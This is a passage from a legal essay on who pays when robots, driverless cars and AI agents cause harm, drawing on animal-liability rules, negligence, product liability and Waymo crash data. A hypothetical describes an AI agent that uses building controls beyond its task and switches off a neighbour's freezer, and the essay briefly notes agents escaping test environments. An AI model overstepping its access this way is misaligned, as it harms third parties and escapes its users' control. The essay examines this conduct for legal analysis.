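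Danaher's most original point is that the amount of control we demand from an animal's owner depends partly on what we think we owe the animal. The Spanish neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by radio, through electrodes he had implanted in its brain. The law could in principle require something similar of everyone who keeps a bull, and Danaher thinks the main reason it doesn't is that we would consider this cruel. If we owe a robot nothing, as Johnson and Verdicchio believe, a court could fairly expect its owner to carry an off switch, and could call him careless for not using it.

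Johnson and Verdicchio's objection is stronger on who should pay than on whether the payer must have been careless. Animal law concentrates on keepers because a dog has no manufacturer. Mrs. Lewis's comparison likewise put the focus on the owner and the garage, and she did not sue whoever built the car. Courts that borrowed only the animal rules for robots would also put the cost on owners, who can supervise a robot but usually can't redesign it. Jain made a similar complaint about the early car cases.

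## Does the court's reasoning hold when no human is driving?

Judge Powell wrote that cars are usually harmless "until human agency intervenes". In 1907 that phrase covered starting a car and then steering it. Pybus did both, so the judges had no reason to separate them. People still start almost every machine, even if only by typing a request or summoning a taxi, but some machines then keep running with nobody steering.

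The premise still holds where a person controls the step that does the harm, as with a power drill, or a chatbot that drafts a letter someone reads before sending. It mostly holds for the automated features in cars on sale to the public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that drivers using General Motors' SuperCruise or Ford's BlueCruise must always stay alert and ready to take over. A driver who fails to do so is in much the same position as Pybus, although the IIHS also warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Casey argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) that the Tesla and Uber crashes newspapers called the first "driverless" deaths were hardly driverless, because the automated systems were not ultimately responsible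 for controlling the cars.

The premise is much weaker for Waymo's taxis, which drive themselves without human supervision under certain conditions. It is also weaker for AI agents, programs that receive a goal and choose their own steps towards it, such as sending emails, running code or operating equipment.

Both of the court's reasons depend on there being a driver. Without one, the danger no longer lies in the person at the wheel, and no responsible person comes between the owner and the harm. This removes the argument that protected Amorous, but it doesn't make the owner liable. A court would still need a rule that makes someone liable.

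### The fishmonger's freezer

Suppose a flower importer rents a unit in a shared warehouse and asks an AI agent, bought from a software developer, to cut its electricity bill. The agent finds that the building's control system accepts commands from any tenant, and it switches off a freezer that appears to be idle. The freezer belongs to the fishmonger next door, and $20,000 worth of fish spoils, though nobody intended the damage.

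Under the wild-animal rule, the fishmonger would not have to prove that anyone was careless, but he would have to prove that the agent switched off the freezer, that agents of its kind are dangerous, and that his loss came from that danger. The court would have to decide what counts as the "species", since an agent that can operate equipment is riskier than one that only writes emails. It would also have to decide who the keeper is. The importer gave the agent its task, but the developer may run it on its own computers and can alter it or shut it down. The Georgia court did not face this question because Candler both owned his baboon and controlled its cage.

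The known-vice rule would probably protect the importer the first time, because it had no reason to expect the agent to switch off strangers' equipment. The developer is in a worse position. If other customers had reported this behavior, the developer knew of the vice in every copy of the agent. A dog's owner never has such knowledge, because one spaniel's bite reveals little about other spaniels.

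In a negligence claim, the fishmonger would have to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a proximate cause of his loss. The importer may have given the agent more access than the task required, and the developer may have tested it badly. The landlord may be the easiest to blame, for letting any tenant's commands reach every freezer. Each could reply that nobody would have foreseen the agent cutting the electricity bill this way, which is the difficulty Calo identifies with emergent behaviour. None could use the intervening-actor defence from *Lewis*, because the agent is not a responsible person. In *Murphy*, the same court had refused to excuse a motorist because of a frightened mule's behaviour.

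The result is odd when the AI agent is compared with an employee. If the importer had asked a clerk to cut the bill and he had carelessly switched off the wrong freezer, the importer would owe damages for his negligence, however carefully it had chosen and supervised him. An AI agent is not an agent in law, because a legal agent must be a person. A company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing a careless clerk with a machine that makes the same mistakes, unless courts extend the rule to machines.

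Under product liability, a maker or seller must pay for harm from a defective product, so the fishmonger's claim would be against the developer. He might first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product and not a service. He would then have to prove a defect. If the agent worked as designed, he would have to prove that the design itself was defective, usually by showing that the developer could reasonably have made it safer, perhaps by having it ask permission before switching anything off. Casey calls "strict" liability a misnomer for such claims because the injured person has to show fault in these cases too.

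If the importer instead wants the fishmonger's unit and tells the agent to ruin his stock, the importer must pay, as it would if it had set a dog on him. The developer can now use the defence that worked for Amorous, because a responsible person did the harm. The defence is good, but not quite as good as in 1907, because Pybus did all the driving himself, whereas the importer typed a sentence and left the agent to work out the rest. A better-designed agent might have refused, so the fishmonger could complain that selling an agent that obeys such orders was itself careless, much as Mrs. Lewis complained about letting a beginner drive.

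### Horses or dogs

In *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, David King argues that horses are a better model for driverless cars than lifts, autopilots or human drivers, because a horse can misunderstand its surroundings and do something dangerous that its rider never wanted. The law firm Wilson Elser, in a summary of King's argument, describes *Alpha Construction v. Brannon* (1960), a Kentucky case in which noise from a truck frightened a horse at the side of the road. In the early motoring cases, cars frightened horses, but King compares the driverless car to the horse itself.

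Duffy and Hopkins (2013), in *Sit, Stay, Drive*, prefer to compare driverless cars with dogs. They point out that dogs and computers are both property and can both act independently of their owners. They note that many states now favour strict liability for dog bites over the older rule that required notice. In a passage quoted by the law firm William Mattar, they call strict liability "an effective method of assessing liability for autonomous creatures". They would apply it to the owners of driverless cars and do not expect it to slow the spread of the technology.

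Comparing a driverless car to a horse leads to a different rule than comparing it to a dog. A horse comes under the known-vice rule, whereas a dog's owner in a strict-liability state is liable even for the first bite. The stricter rule for dogs reflects a decision about who should bear the cost of bites, and nothing about a driverless car makes it more like a dog than a horse in that respect. Duffy and Hopkins need a reason beyond the resemblance to make the same decision about cars.

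It also matters who the owner is, because a robotaxi company can improve the driving software and a family that owns a driverless car cannot. Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine is hard to apply to driverless cars. It makes an owner liable for the negligence of anyone he lets use his car, and when nobody is driving, it is unclear whose negligence that would be.

### Proving fault without a driver

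Many scholars doubt that an injured person could find the fault in millions of lines of software. Casey replies that the injured person doesn't need to, because courts have long inferred carelessness from the circumstances of an accident, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Calo's example of a barrel falling from a warehouse is a typical case. Modern machines also record their accidents in far more detail than any witness could.

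Casey's main example is a crash in San Francisco in December 2017. A car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was changing lanes at twelve miles an hour when a minivan ahead slowed down. The car moved back into its old lane and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had ridden into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson for overtaking unsafely. He sued General Motors the next month, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. A record of the three vehicles' positions would help a court decide, without anyone reading the car's code, whether a careful driver would have moved back.

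This is persuasive for cars, because judges and juries know how a careful driver behaves. It may work for the freezer as well. A careful building manager would have checked whose freezer it was, and the agent's log might show that the agent did not. But the developer would have the log, and proof that the agent behaved badly would not show whether the importer, the developer or the landlord should pay.

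Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, also thinks ordinary rules will be enough for most harm from AI. He describes negligence and product liability as flexible doctrines that have long dealt with new technologies, and would leave most of the remaining losses to insurance. Gifford expects a bigger change, at least for driverless cars. In his model, the choice of liability rule depends on how often a technology injures people, how badly, how hard the claims are to prove, and how useful the technology is. He predicts something like workers' compensation, a no-fault scheme in which injured people don't have to prove which party was at fault but receive limited damages. The fishmonger might well accept limited damages, since three businesses can each blame the other two.

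### Whether replacing the driver is itself a wrong

Tilley's *Just Strict Liability* (2022) makes a moral argument for strict liability. People avoid hurting one another by noticing who is nearby, guessing what they will do and adjusting in time. Someone who hands this work to a thing that cannot do it as a human would, she argues, has given up the ability to take care not to hurt others, and that is a wrong even if the choice was reasonable and the risk is low. She would apply negligence when a machine assists a person who keeps control, as in a car with driver assistance, and strict liability when it replaces the person, as in a driverless car.

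Her distinction explains why nobody needed strict liability to condemn Pybus, who could have seen the children and slowed down.

Henderson objects that no current theory of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, could justify strict liability for AI alone. This does not quite answer Tilley, because her rule also covers dynamite. Her theory has more trouble with a machine that is safer than the person it replaces. If a driverless taxi is less likely to hit a pedestrian than a human driver is, it is hard to see how the company wrongs the pedestrian by using it. Tilley answers that the pedestrian was entitled to human care, but most pedestrians would presumably prefer the lower risk of being hit. One could still argue that because the company profits from the service, it should pay for the crashes that remain. That is a respectable reason for strict liability, but it is an economic one, and Tilley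 set out to avoid relying on economic reasons.

### Tigers and dynamite

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes the nearest modern equivalent of the wild-animal rule. He compares developing the most advanced AI with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that the law imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that create large risks for others even when people carry them out carefully. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests two ways to extend this liability to AI. Courts could apply the existing doctrine to training and deploying AI systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties", or state legislatures could tell them to.

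Henderson replies that AI activities are too varied for one rule, and that an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. He is right about a blanket rule, but the wild-animal rule never covered all animals, and Weil's proposal would not cover treadmills. The requirement that the activity be uncommon is probably a bigger obstacle. Few companies train the most advanced models, while ordinary businesses use AI every day, so the doctrine fits the developer in the freezer example better than the importer.

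Weil and Henderson also disagree about catastrophes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards, so companies have little reason to fear a judgment. He therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages on top of compensation in smaller cases, so that developers pay for the larger risk in advance. Henderson would deal with potential catastrophes through legislation for particular fields. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have likewise argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), because he thinks liability deals directly with the central problem.

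### How dangerous driverless taxis are

The case for treating driverless taxis as a dangerous species looks weak on the available figures. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. The totals imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance.

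The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, but it does not raise the rate for serious crashes.

These are a company's figures about its own product, so the IIHS study is a useful check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. According to the IIHS, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was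 small.

Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look better, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, because an empty taxi has no passenger to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. But the empty cars cannot explain the results for pedestrians, who matter most for a comparison with Branch Lewis. Waymo counted seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against about 93 expected from human drivers.

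Deaths are too rare to support firm conclusions. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a 2016 paper which calculated that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

A low crash rate would not defeat every claim. The rate is low compared with that of average drivers, some of whom are drunk or half asleep, while negligence law expects reasonable care. Courts may even expect more of a machine than of a person. Casey cites *Arnold v. Reuther* (1957), in which a Louisiana court remarked that a human being lacks a radar machine's ability "to discover danger before it becomes manifest", but a driverless car may have radar. A fleet that is safe on average can still share one known fault, and the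 known-vice rule would suit that case.

We can infer very little about general AI agents from the taxi figures. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the driverless vehicles they studied. Driving is a single task, so its risks can be measured per mile and compared with those of millions of human drivers. An agent may do tasks as different as cutting an electricity bill and rewriting a payroll program, and there is no obvious equivalent of a mile. A person can also give it access to new equipment in minutes, which changes what it can damage. AI agents have already got out of test environments. Animal law has dealt with escapes for centuries, and the escape of Candler's baboon from its cage did not excuse him from paying.

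### The law in December 2026

American courts do not yet seem to have decided whether to treat AI systems like animals. Casey recounts that a federal appeals judge said in 1984 that "robots cannot be sued", which is also true of dogs. Nilsson therefore had to sue General Motors, even though he accused the car of bad driving.

Congress may act first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft has one Republican backer. As with the animal rules, defendants could not escape liability by showing that nobody intended the harm. But the draft would make the maker liable instead of the keeper, so in the freezer example the fishmonger would seek compensation from the developer instead of the importer. The version with the malicious importer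 is harder, because the user intended the damage and the developer did not. If "unintended" refers only to the developer's intentions, the developer could be liable for the modern equivalent of Pybus.
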